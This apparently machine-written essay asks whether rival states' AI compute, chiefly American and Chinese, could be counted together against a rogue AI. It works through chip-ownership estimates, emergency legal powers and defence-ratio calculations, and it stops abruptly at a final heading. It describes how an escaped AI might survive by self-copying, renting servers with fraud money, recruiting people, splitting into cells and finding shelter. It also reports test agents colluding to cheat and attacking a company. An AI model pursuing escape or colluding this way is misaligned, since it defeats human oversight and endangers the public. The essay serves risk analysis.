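# Whether rival states' compute can be counted together against a rogue AI

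## The compute-ratio argument and what it assumes about rivals

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers call this hardware compute, and law-abiding companies and governments own nearly all of it. Some researchers find this reassuring. Their compute-ratio argument is that an AI system that escaped human control would have to run on whatever chips it could rent, buy or steal, while its opponents could use almost all the rest.

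But those opponents include the United States and China, which are rivals. They compete to build the most capable AI, restrict each other's access to technology, and plan for a possible war with each other. The compute-ratio argument still adds their chips together. No crisis has yet tested whether those chips can be counted together against a rogue AI, so the evidence is indirect.

### Terms

The usual yardstick for AI chips is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, or about $30,000 each. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two, so a data centre with 1,000 such chips and 1,000 H100s holds 3,000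 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and every government, and that they cannot readily stop. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's data centre and rents servers with money from fraud. A model that steals secrets on the orders of an intelligence agency is dangerous but not rogue, because a government wants it to. The legitimate share is the fraction of world compute that lawful actors hold. If the world had one million H100-equivalents and a rogue AI ran on 10,000 of them, the legitimate share would be 99%.

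A bloc is a state together with the firms and partner countries whose compute it can command or strongly influence. Commandable compute is the narrower category that a government could in practice direct, or order switched off, in an emergency. A data centre that an American company runs abroad may belong to the American bloc even though the US government could not switch it off without the host country's help.

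### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The amount of work that AI systems can do grows with the compute they run on.
2. Lawful actors hold almost all of the world's compute.
3. In a crisis, lawful actors would use their compute against the rogue AI.
4. Therefore the rogue AI would lose.

Paul Christiano (2019) made an early, related argument about resources in general in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagined that people control 99% of resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. People could then split into 99 coalitions, each as rich as the AI, and each could copy whatever strategy the AI used to gain influence. Together they should expect to end up with 99% of the total. This version requires less cooperation than later ones because the coalitions need no common plan, but its conclusion is also weaker because the AI keeps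 its 1%. Christiano treated a coordinated effort to shut the AI down as a way to do even better.

The version about chips emerged from a 2024 discussion on LessWrong and its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) warned that AI systems able to copy themselves and adapt in the wild would bring the world near a point of no return. Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that such systems would operate at the fringes of society and have to evade constant attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less compute. He limited the claim to AI of roughly human ability or slightly above, and granted that superintelligent systems could do all this.

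Another participant agreed that rogue agents could hardly compete with lawful actors "with many more GPUs" (graphics processing units, chips such as the H100), at least if those actors did not slow their own work down. But the same participant thought it might be very hard to shut the rogue agents down completely, because they could recruit people to buy chips in shops, set up fake start-ups, and split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. A rough calculation in the thread shows that they would need little hardware, since a very large model could run on 20 servers with eight H100s each, joined by an ordinary network connection. At $30,000 a chip, the chips would cost under $5 million. So even in its original form, the argument ruled out a rogue AI catching up but not one surviving.

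The participants in that exchange were judging much weaker systems than those of late 2026, but the argument is still in use. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, restated it in January 2025. His *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) proposed that the harm an AI can do depends on its power relative to others, and that compute is a first approximation to that power. The argument appeared again on LessWrong in 2026, with more economics. In that version, an escaped model would start with a tiny fraction of the leading companies' compute, in a world where lawful copies of equally good models were already guarding networks, but the defenders' advantage would disappear if regulation kept the best lawful models out of use.

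In the LessWrong comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, commenters disagreed about whether AI work scales with compute. One suspected that excellent AI research needs very little compute, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained a leading model for $6 million while four American companies spent around $210 billion on infrastructure. Another replied that the $6 million covered only the final training run, and that the experiments behind it must have cost far more. That seems right, but a rogue AI that stole a finished model would not have to pay for those experiments.

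### The defender handicap

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow until something is said about how hard defence is. The defender handicap is the number of units of compute that defenders need to offset one unit used by a rogue AI. Write *R* for the rogue AI's compute, *D* for the compute actually at work on defence, and *h* for the handicap. The defenders prevail if

*D* > *h* × *R*.

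With a handicap of 100, a rogue AI running on 1,000 H100-equivalents ties down 100,000.

The only numbers in these debates are guesses about people rather than chips. In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak supposed that 50 biologists were trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it. He thought the 5,000 would have a good chance, so he was guessing that the handicap is below 100. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that it could be well over 100 for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. He wrote that antibiotics could perhaps protect people from them, but not most large plants. Barak said that he was no expert in biology and could not easily argue about such scenarios. A handicap of 100 is therefore useful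 as an illustration but not as an estimate.

Greenblatt also made a point that applies to any argument from ratios. If an AI starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries, it becomes the larger party. A starting ratio of a thousand to one is a poor guide to the outcome if a single attack can change it that much.

### Where the rivals come in

The premise that lawful actors would use their compute against the rogue AI is the weakest of the three, regardless of foreign policy, because most compute is busy with something else. Barak divides compute by use into attack, defence and neutral commercial work, and defence has to outweigh attack. A lawfully owned chip that answers customers' questions all day adds nothing to defence. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety at all times, which would be unnecessary if lawful ownership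 were enough.

A government can close part of this gap within its own country by giving orders, but Washington cannot direct a data centre in Inner Mongolia, nor can Beijing direct one in Virginia. For the two countries' chips to count as one total, both governments would have to recognise the same enemy at about the same time, and each would have to prefer fighting it to gaining on the other. The premise assumes all of this by treating rival states as a single actor, though no government commands them all. In Christiano's version, "we" control the resources. The participant who wrote of "many more GPUs" thought that "the world" could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply.

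The 2024 thread included doubts about this. One commenter said that dealing with self-replicating AI would require either the consent of dozens of countries or cyberattacks on foreign soil. The commenter who wrote "many more GPUs" conceded that even if the United States and its allies confiscated chips on a large scale, laxer rules in some other countries would be enough for the rogue agents. Ngo came closest to discussing the rivalry. He compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme, which he considered a side problem next to an arms race between the United States and China. If the two found the will to end their race, he argued, China could also press North Korea to stop. On this account, the great powers cooperate first, and that lets them defeat the smaller threat. The comparison offers little reassurance, because the arms race continues and North Korea already has nuclear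 weapons.

Barak also uses North Korea as his example of a hostile actor that stronger ones hold in check. When commenters on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* pressed him, he said that unaligned AI must be completely dominated, as the United States dominates North Korea, and that a balance like the nuclear one between the United States and Russia would not be enough. He also hoped that compute would stay largely with entities "at least somewhat responsive to the will of the people". An American who took that condition literally might exclude the Chinese state's compute from the total. Barak does not draw that conclusion, and he does not say how to count rival governments' compute.

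The omission matters most when the handicap is high. Suppose lawful actors hold 99 units of compute, a rogue AI holds one, and the handicap is 80. If every lawful unit is used for defence, the defenders win. If a third of those units belong to a rival who does not join the defence, 66 remain and the defenders lose, although the legitimate share is still 99%. With a handicap of 10, the defenders would win even without the rival.

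### Five relations a rival's compute can have to one's own defence

A rival can do several things between joining a common defence and attacking it. The table lists the possible relations from most helpful to most harmful, with examples from Washington's point of view.

| Relation | What the rival does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Puts its compute, or the results of using it, to work under an agreed plan | Chinese and American data centres divide a list of software flaws and repair half each |
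| Parallel, with shared information | Runs its own defence and passes on what it learns | Beijing describes a hacking method that the AI has used in China |
| Deconflicted | Runs its own defence and coordinates only to avoid collisions | Beijing gives notice before it disconnects part of its network |
| Idle | Neither helps nor hinders | Chinese cloud companies go on serving their customers |
| Hostile | Uses its compute against the other defenders, or knowingly lets the AI use it | Chinese agencies exploit the confusion to break into American networks |

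Two governments can pool their compute by dividing the work and exchanging results, without handing over chips or letting foreign engineers into their data centres. Sharing information requires less cooperation and could still be very useful, because the value of a warning doesn't depend on how many chips the sender owns. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The channel could carry this kind of information, but it would not by itself put any Chinese chips to work on an American problem.

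Deconfliction matters more when the defences are drastic. In a report for the American research institute RAND, Michael Vermeer examined technical ways of stopping a rogue AI. One was to set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude, creating an electromagnetic pulse that might disable the electronics the AI runs on. He found the effect highly uncertain and the option very unattractive in all but extreme circumstances, partly because it could lead to nuclear escalation. A government that saw such a weapon explode above its territory would have little reason to assume that an AI was the target. Shutting down internet routes would be less violent, but it would still disrupt essential services, possibly in countries that had not agreed to it.

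Idle compute adds nothing to the total available against a rogue AI, and the AI may be able to use it. One participant in the 2024 thread mentioned renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. A rogue AI could do the same and gain the use of chips that nobody is guarding. If this continues because the local authority does not notice the AI, tolerates it or protects it, the AI has found shelter. The authority counts as hostile if it knowingly protects the AI, whatever it says in public, and as idle if it does not notice the AI. Parts of one bloc can also act differently at the same time. A company may warn its foreign competitors while its country's military prepares to exploit their trouble.

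### Where the AI arises and which government is counting

Wijk reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test environment used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that the episode included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If a rogue AI began in the same way, inside an American company, the American government would have legal power over the developer and access to its records, its engineers and the original model. It could also order the data centre where the AI started to shut down. Chinese compute would matter little in the first hours, but more if the AI spread to servers in China. The Chinese government would have to decide whether the rogue AI was an accident or an American weapon disguised as one.

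If the AI instead began in a Chinese laboratory, Washington would need Beijing to shut the laboratory down and share honest information far more than it would need Chinese chips for its own defence. The AI might also take over the host country's chips first, in which case it would already control part of the compute that a foreign government had been counting on. If the AI were first noticed in a third country, on rented servers and with no known developer, neither government would have the developer's records and both would have grounds for suspicion.

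The total also depends on which government is counting. Each can count the compute it commands with some confidence, but has to discount the other's according to its doubts about how the other will act. The American bloc holds more compute than the Chinese one, so a Chinese planner who leaves the rival's chips out of the total loses more than an American planner who does the same. The two planners could agree on every fact about the rogue AI and apply the same handicap, yet still disagree about whether they could defeat it alone.

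## Chip counts: which government could command which compute

Both planners would need a count of the world's AI chips before discounting anything. The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Its main count groups chips by owner, which is easier to find out than which government could command them.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

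Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have delivered since 2022, using revenue, typical prices and occasional announcements. Some steps are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips rests largely on two data centres with about 1.3 million chips of one model, and on a judgement that these are perhaps half of all such chips in use.

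To divide the chips among owners, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's data-centre revenue by customer using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the result against some of the companies' capital spending. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of this revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of it to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It also assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves, and assigns Chinese companies all of Huawei's AI chips and the weaker models that Nvidia and AMD made for China to comply with American export controls. Epoch AI runs a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and a 90% range. Its *AI Chip Owners* compares chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

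By the end of 2025 the five chip sellers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of these, about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had fallen over time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation. Google alone owned about 5 million. Two other American companies, the cloud provider CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, owned about 1.4 million between them, which brings the identified American share to roughly 78%.

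Some of these chips were not yet running, because installation takes weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. The ownership figures are now a year old, and the stock has grown fast since. Epoch AI's newer releases, which count chips by location and by user, give China a larger share.

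### Why other figures for China are higher

China's share of the same stock more than doubles when measured by the power the chips draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts that share at 11.5%. Chinese-owned chips do less work per watt, so they make up more of the stock's power use than of its computing. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The American Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 860 per megawatt.

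Power is a poor measure of what chips can do, but H100-equivalents can undervalue chips that are slow at arithmetic but move data to and from memory quickly. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, is one such chip. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Much of the work of defence, such as searching software for flaws, would consist of running finished models, so 5% probably understates what China's chips could contribute.

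Older estimates of China's share, from 10 to 15%, come from lists of large computing clusters. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on about 500 systems and found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a later tally of a larger version of the dataset, gives 77.6% and 10.8%. These lists depend on what owners announce. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Because so much is missing in every country, China's true share could be higher or lower.

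The 5% figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing on the way to lawful buyers or reached China, then adjusts for undetected cases by assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the total. The second multiplies the number of Chinese black-market dealers by the amount each is likely to sell. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total already includes these chips under other owners, so counting them as China's raises China's share to about 9%, with a range of roughly 7 to 14%. The weakest part of this calculation is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

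Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. In October 2026 Epoch AI used such records to count chips by location. It found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 10% is close to the 9% above, which is mildly reassuring, though the two estimates cover different periods.

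Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which neither an ownership count nor a location count gives to China. ChinaTalk tried in April 2026 to count everything that Chinese users could reach:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
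| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's compute. It includes some 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, which Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently, estimated compute from the needs of Chinese AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The largest item is the least certain, because American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. The figure for it also predates the November 2026 American limits on remote access.

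### Huawei's output in 2026

China's own production will not raise its share soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or under 4%. Even at the extremes of the estimate, Huawei reaches only 6%. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

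A separate estimate agrees. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its output at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. New American compute also comes from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies the AI chips that Google designs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is more than twice the computing power Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year.

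Imports could change the Chinese total faster than Huawei's production can. IFP, another American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese orders by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so that batch would equal more than a quarter of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing's hesitation suggests that it will accept less compute to depend less on American chips.

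### Owner, location, user and government

A chip has an owner, a location, a user and at least one government that can give orders about it, and these can belong to different countries. For example, an American cloud company could own a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with Nvidia chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s, and rent all of it to a Chinese technology company. ChinaTalk describes a real cluster in Johor that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

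Epoch AI's ownership data would assign all 50,000 chips to the American company. A count by location would assign them to Malaysia, and ChinaTalk's method would assign them to China. None of these methods measures who could command the chips in an emergency. Washington could order the American company to close the customer's account. Beijing could order the Chinese company to stop its jobs or run different ones. Malaysia could send in the police or have the power cut off.

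If a rogue AI were running on part of this data centre, any one of the three governments could probably stop it, provided that government knew about it and the others did not obstruct the order. Using the same chips for defence is harder. Beijing could have its company run a defensive program there, but only while the American owner kept the account open and Malaysia kept the power on. Washington could ask the owner to evict the customer and run an American program instead, but Malaysia might object to a foreign government taking over a business on its soil. A government could therefore help switch off far more compute than it could use.

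The owner's nationality is not always clear either. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may trace back to China. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, its Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. If a company like this owned the Johor data centre, the US government would have no American owner to instruct. It could threaten to cut off future chips and Nvidia's technical support, but a cutoff would be slow to take effect in an emergency.

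Inside the United States, it matters less that chips are often owned by one company and used by another, because both answer to the same government, but it affects who should receive an order. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them, and its compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An order to OpenAI could change what those chips were doing, but an order to switch them off would have to reach the cloud companies too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) now tracks the compute available to the largest developers separately for this reason. The five American developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran work such as advertising and video recommendations, and a government that wanted it for defence would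 have to move it to entirely different work.

### What Washington and Beijing could order

Neither government owns much of the compute it would need. In Pilz and colleagues' worldwide data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Beijing steers construction more than Washington does. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project to expand and connect data centres across China. But Epoch AI's "China" category consists of chips sold to Chinese companies, which the state does not necessarily own. In an emergency, both governments would have to give orders to private firms.

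The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the American statute best suited to directing compute. Section 101 allows the president to make companies put contracts for national defence ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could order computing time from Amazon or Microsoft, and they would have to serve it first. Section 707 protects a company that complies from claims by the customers it displaces. The Trump administration used the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, but no president is known to have used it to take over a large part of a cloud company's capacity. Its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

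The US law that comes closest to authorising a shutdown order, as distinct from an order to prioritise a contract, may be section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It allows the president to close facilities for wire communication, or place them under government control, once he proclaims a state or threat of war. Courts have not settled whether a data centre is such a facility, or whether an AI with no state behind it could pose a threat of war.

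The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use this power to cut off a Chinese company's access to the chips it rents. But the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, which would be hard to argue if the AI had escaped from a laboratory in California. A president who acted without any statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company that discovered a rogue AI in its own data centre might switch the machines off before getting legal advice.

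Beijing's powers are wider on paper. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it orders a mobilisation, and organisations must comply. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, gives governments at county level and above a similar power over property in natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public-security incidents. A rogue AI could plausibly count as an accident or a public-security incident. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, permits temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

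China has more practice at cutting connections than at redirecting compute. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. There is no public record of Beijing ordering Alibaba or Tencent to turn a large share of their AI chips over to an emergency task, so nobody outside the government knows how long that would take. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to direct, because dealers often sell them in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred, and officials may have no list of where they are. But their owners have little reason to hide them from Beijing, since selling them is legal in China, according to Epoch AI.

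### What would hinder joint use

Even two governments willing to combine their compute would have to make their software work on different chips. Most developers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature, so in practice Huawei's chips probably fall further behind Nvidia's than their specifications suggest. A defensive program written for one system would need adapting and testing before it ran well on the other. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that many developers, both Chinese and American, had trained on Nvidia chips. China's Zhipu AI was the only notable developer that had disclosed training on Huawei chips.

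This obstacle is smaller than the rivalry between the two companies suggests. By ChinaTalk's figures, about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese users comes from foreign chips that they bought, smuggled or rent, and nearly all of these are probably American designs. American software would run on those chips with little change. That share is likely to fall, since Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. *Stack battles* (2026), from the European think tank Bruegel, describes a contest between the US and China that now covers software as well as chips.

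The links between chips differ too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's newer network for connecting chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. This would matter a great deal if the two countries trained one model across both sets of chips, but barely at all if they divided the work and exchanged only results.

Secrecy would interfere even with divided work. A company that runs its best model on a rival's chips has to send the rival the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the rival could copy them. Developers are becoming more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and the most common form of release let customers send questions to a model without receiving its weights. A Chinese team could use an American model this way during a crisis,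 but its questions about its own networks would show the Americans where those networks were weak. Models with published weights avoid part of the problem, since each side can run a copy on its own chips.

Fear of sabotage is harder to remove. If Chinese engineers repair half the software flaws on a shared list, American engineers have to consider that one of the repairs might contain a backdoor. They can test the repairs, but testing takes time and compute, and a clever backdoor may go undetected. Anyone with the list could also use it to attack flaws that haven't been repaired yet. China has raised similar worries about hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such feature. In a crisis, a Chinese commander might not trust American chips, even those in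 Chinese data centres.

### Estimates of commandable compute

The ranges below are shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The American range runs from the 72% of compute on American soil to the 78% that identified American companies own, both rounded. China's range combines the official count with the low and high estimates of smuggling. Third countries get the remainder, which shrinks if Washington can command American-owned data centres abroad. Many of the largest buyers in third countries are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so the United States and its partners together might command close to 90%.

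These figures are upper limits, reached only if companies obey government orders and every chip sold is running. Probably 20 to 40% of the chips were still awaiting installation. There is no public estimate of how much compute either government could move to defensive work within days.

| Compute | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Who could order it switched off | Who could direct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
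| On American soil or owned by American companies | 70–80% | 14–16 million | Washington; abroad, also the host government | Washington, through the companies; abroad, only if the host allows it |
| On Chinese soil | 7–14% | 1.4–2.7 million | Beijing | Beijing, through the companies; smuggled chips least reliably |
| In third countries, beyond Washington's command | 10–20% | 2–4 million | The host government | The host government, often an American partner |
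| Rented abroad by Chinese companies (already counted in the American and third-country rows) | 3–9% | 0.6–1.8 million | The host, the owner's government or Beijing | Beijing, while the owner and the host allow it |

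## Calculations: how the ratio changes with the rival's role

A planner in either capital could turn these shares into a ratio of defending compute to rogue compute. The planner would first have to decide how much of each bloc's compute would really be at work, and on whose side. The effective ratio allows for both. Each bloc gets a fraction for the compute it commits, and a sign for what that compute does: +1 if it works against the rogue AI, 0 if it neither helps nor harms, and −1 if it works against the other defenders. Write *C* for a bloc's compute, *f* for the fraction, *s* for the sign and *R* for the rogue AI's compute. Then

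effective ratio = sum over all blocs of (*C* × *f* × *s*) ÷ *R*.

The defenders win if this ratio is larger than the defender handicap. Chips that the rogue AI takes over move from the top of the fraction to the bottom.

The signs are a crude measure of a rival's role. A rival that pools its compute and one that only deconflicts both count as +1, although the second will repeat work that others have already done. The −1 probably understates the harm a hostile rival does, because −1 means that one defending chip cancels one attacking chip, and it takes several defending chips if attackers have the advantage.

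### A worked example

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 1 million of them Chinese, and a rogue AI runs on 20,000 outside China. The first two figures are rounded from counts for the end of 2025. The third is illustrative and assumes a rogue AI that is already well established, since 20,000 H100s would cost about $600 million. If the rogue AI had 10,000 instead, the ratios below would roughly double, except where it also gains Chinese chips.

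If all lawful compute goes to defence, the defenders have 19.98 million H100-equivalents against the rogue AI's 20,000, a ratio of 999 to 1. Without China the ratio is 949 to 1. Chinese help therefore changes the outcome for the rest of the world only if the handicap lies between 949 and 999.

China's million chips give it a ratio of only 50 to 1 on its own, about a twentieth of the combined ratio. With a handicap of 100, that is too low to win, though the rest of the world still wins without China.

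Errors in the chip counts hardly affect this result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the Chinese figure were wrong by that much, the ratio without China would still be between 924 and 966. Installation delays matter more, because the chips not yet running at the end of 2025 were at least four times China's total in the example.

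### Commitment, hostility and shelter

No government could put all its compute on defence. If the rest of the world commits 5%, or 949,000 H100-equivalents, the ratio falls from 949 to 47. That would still be a large mobilisation, close to all the compute that the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Large blocks of compute can change users by contract. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching 5% would take about three transfers of that size at once, and there would probably not be months to negotiate them.

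Low commitment also makes hostility more dangerous. If everyone else commits fully and China turns all its compute against them, the ratio is still 899 to 1. But if the others commit only 5%, a fully hostile China uses more compute against them than they have committed, and the effective ratio drops below zero. China is even more exposed, because the rest of the world could cancel China's entire defence with 5.3% of its own compute.

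If the rogue AI finds shelter in China and gains a fifth of Chinese compute, it adds 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. It then has 220,000 in all, and the rest of the world's ratio falls from 949 to 86 even with full commitment. The same 200,000 chips would have added only 10 to the ratio if China had used them for defence. If China pools its other 800,000 chips with the rest of the world's, the ratio rises only to 90.

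If the rest of the world commits 5% of its compute, it has about a 4 to 1 advantage over the rogue AI, which is not enough to overcome a tenfold handicap. Winning would take 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 12% of its compute.

The United States might also reserve some compute in case China exploits the crisis. Suppose American companies hold 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. If Washington reserved a tenth of that to guard against China, the common defence would lose 1.5 million, more than China could contribute by joining. The same is true at lower levels of commitment. Suppose everyone commits 5% and the United States assigns half of its part, 375,000 H100-equivalents, to guarding against China. A Chinese promise to stay out of American networks would release those 375,000 if Washington believed it, while Chinese participation at 5% would add 50,000. Deconfliction could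 therefore be worth several times more to Washington than China's compute, even though it adds no chips to the total.

The table repeats the example with China at 11%, near the middle of the 7 to 14% that Beijing could probably command. The figures in the table are ratios to one.

| Who defends, and with how much | China holds 5% | China holds 11% |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful compute | 999 | 999 |
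| The world without China | 949 | 889 |
| China alone | 50 | 110 |
| The world without China, committing 5% | 47 | 44 |
| The same, with half of the American part guarding against China | 29 | 26 |
| The world without China, after the rogue AI gains a fifth of Chinese compute | 86 | 39 |
| The same, committing 5% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| The same, with half of the American part guarding against China | 2.6 | 1.1 |

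With the larger compute figure, China can defend itself better, and it now survives a handicap of 100 if it commits all its compute. For everyone else, the larger figure makes little difference if China only stays out, but it more than halves their ratio if the rogue AI finds shelter in China.

### How large the handicap might be

Whether 47 to 1 is enough depends on the handicap, and cybersecurity research gives very different estimates of it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that one kind of attack on the people who maintain shared software cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and that automated defences caught only about 62% of attempts. A handicap of 1,000 would exceed even the 999 to 1 ratio from counting every lawful chip in the world. But the 1,000 figure is a ratio of costs for one kind of attack, and much of the defender's cost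 is human experts' time.

At the other extreme, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) examined contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the system running, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. That would fit a handicap near one, but the contests could have missed a real difference, and the paper compared how often each side succeeded, not how much compute it needed. Outside contests, defenders also have to install repairs on systems that cannot easily be taken offline, such as those in hospitals.

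The handicap may grow as defenders add more AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers gain partly by degrading the defenders' AI systems. In this model, the more defensive AI there is to degrade, the more an extra unit of attack achieves relative to an extra unit of defence. A defender with an early advantage can lose it by expanding, so doubling the compute on defence might not double the size of rogue AI that defenders could hold off.

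*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on an analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first but eventually favours defenders, who can find and close the remaining gaps. According to the paper, this depends on organisations making the investment. Small organisations with old systems may not, no matter how many chips their country has.

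Biology could be worse for defenders than computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. The report does not settle how governments could shift the balance towards defence. On this evidence, the handicap could be anywhere from about one to about a thousand, depending on the attack. That range is far wider than the gap between 949 and 999, so knowing the handicap more precisely would help an American planner much more than an exact count of Chinese chips.

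### EleutherAI's model of AI governability

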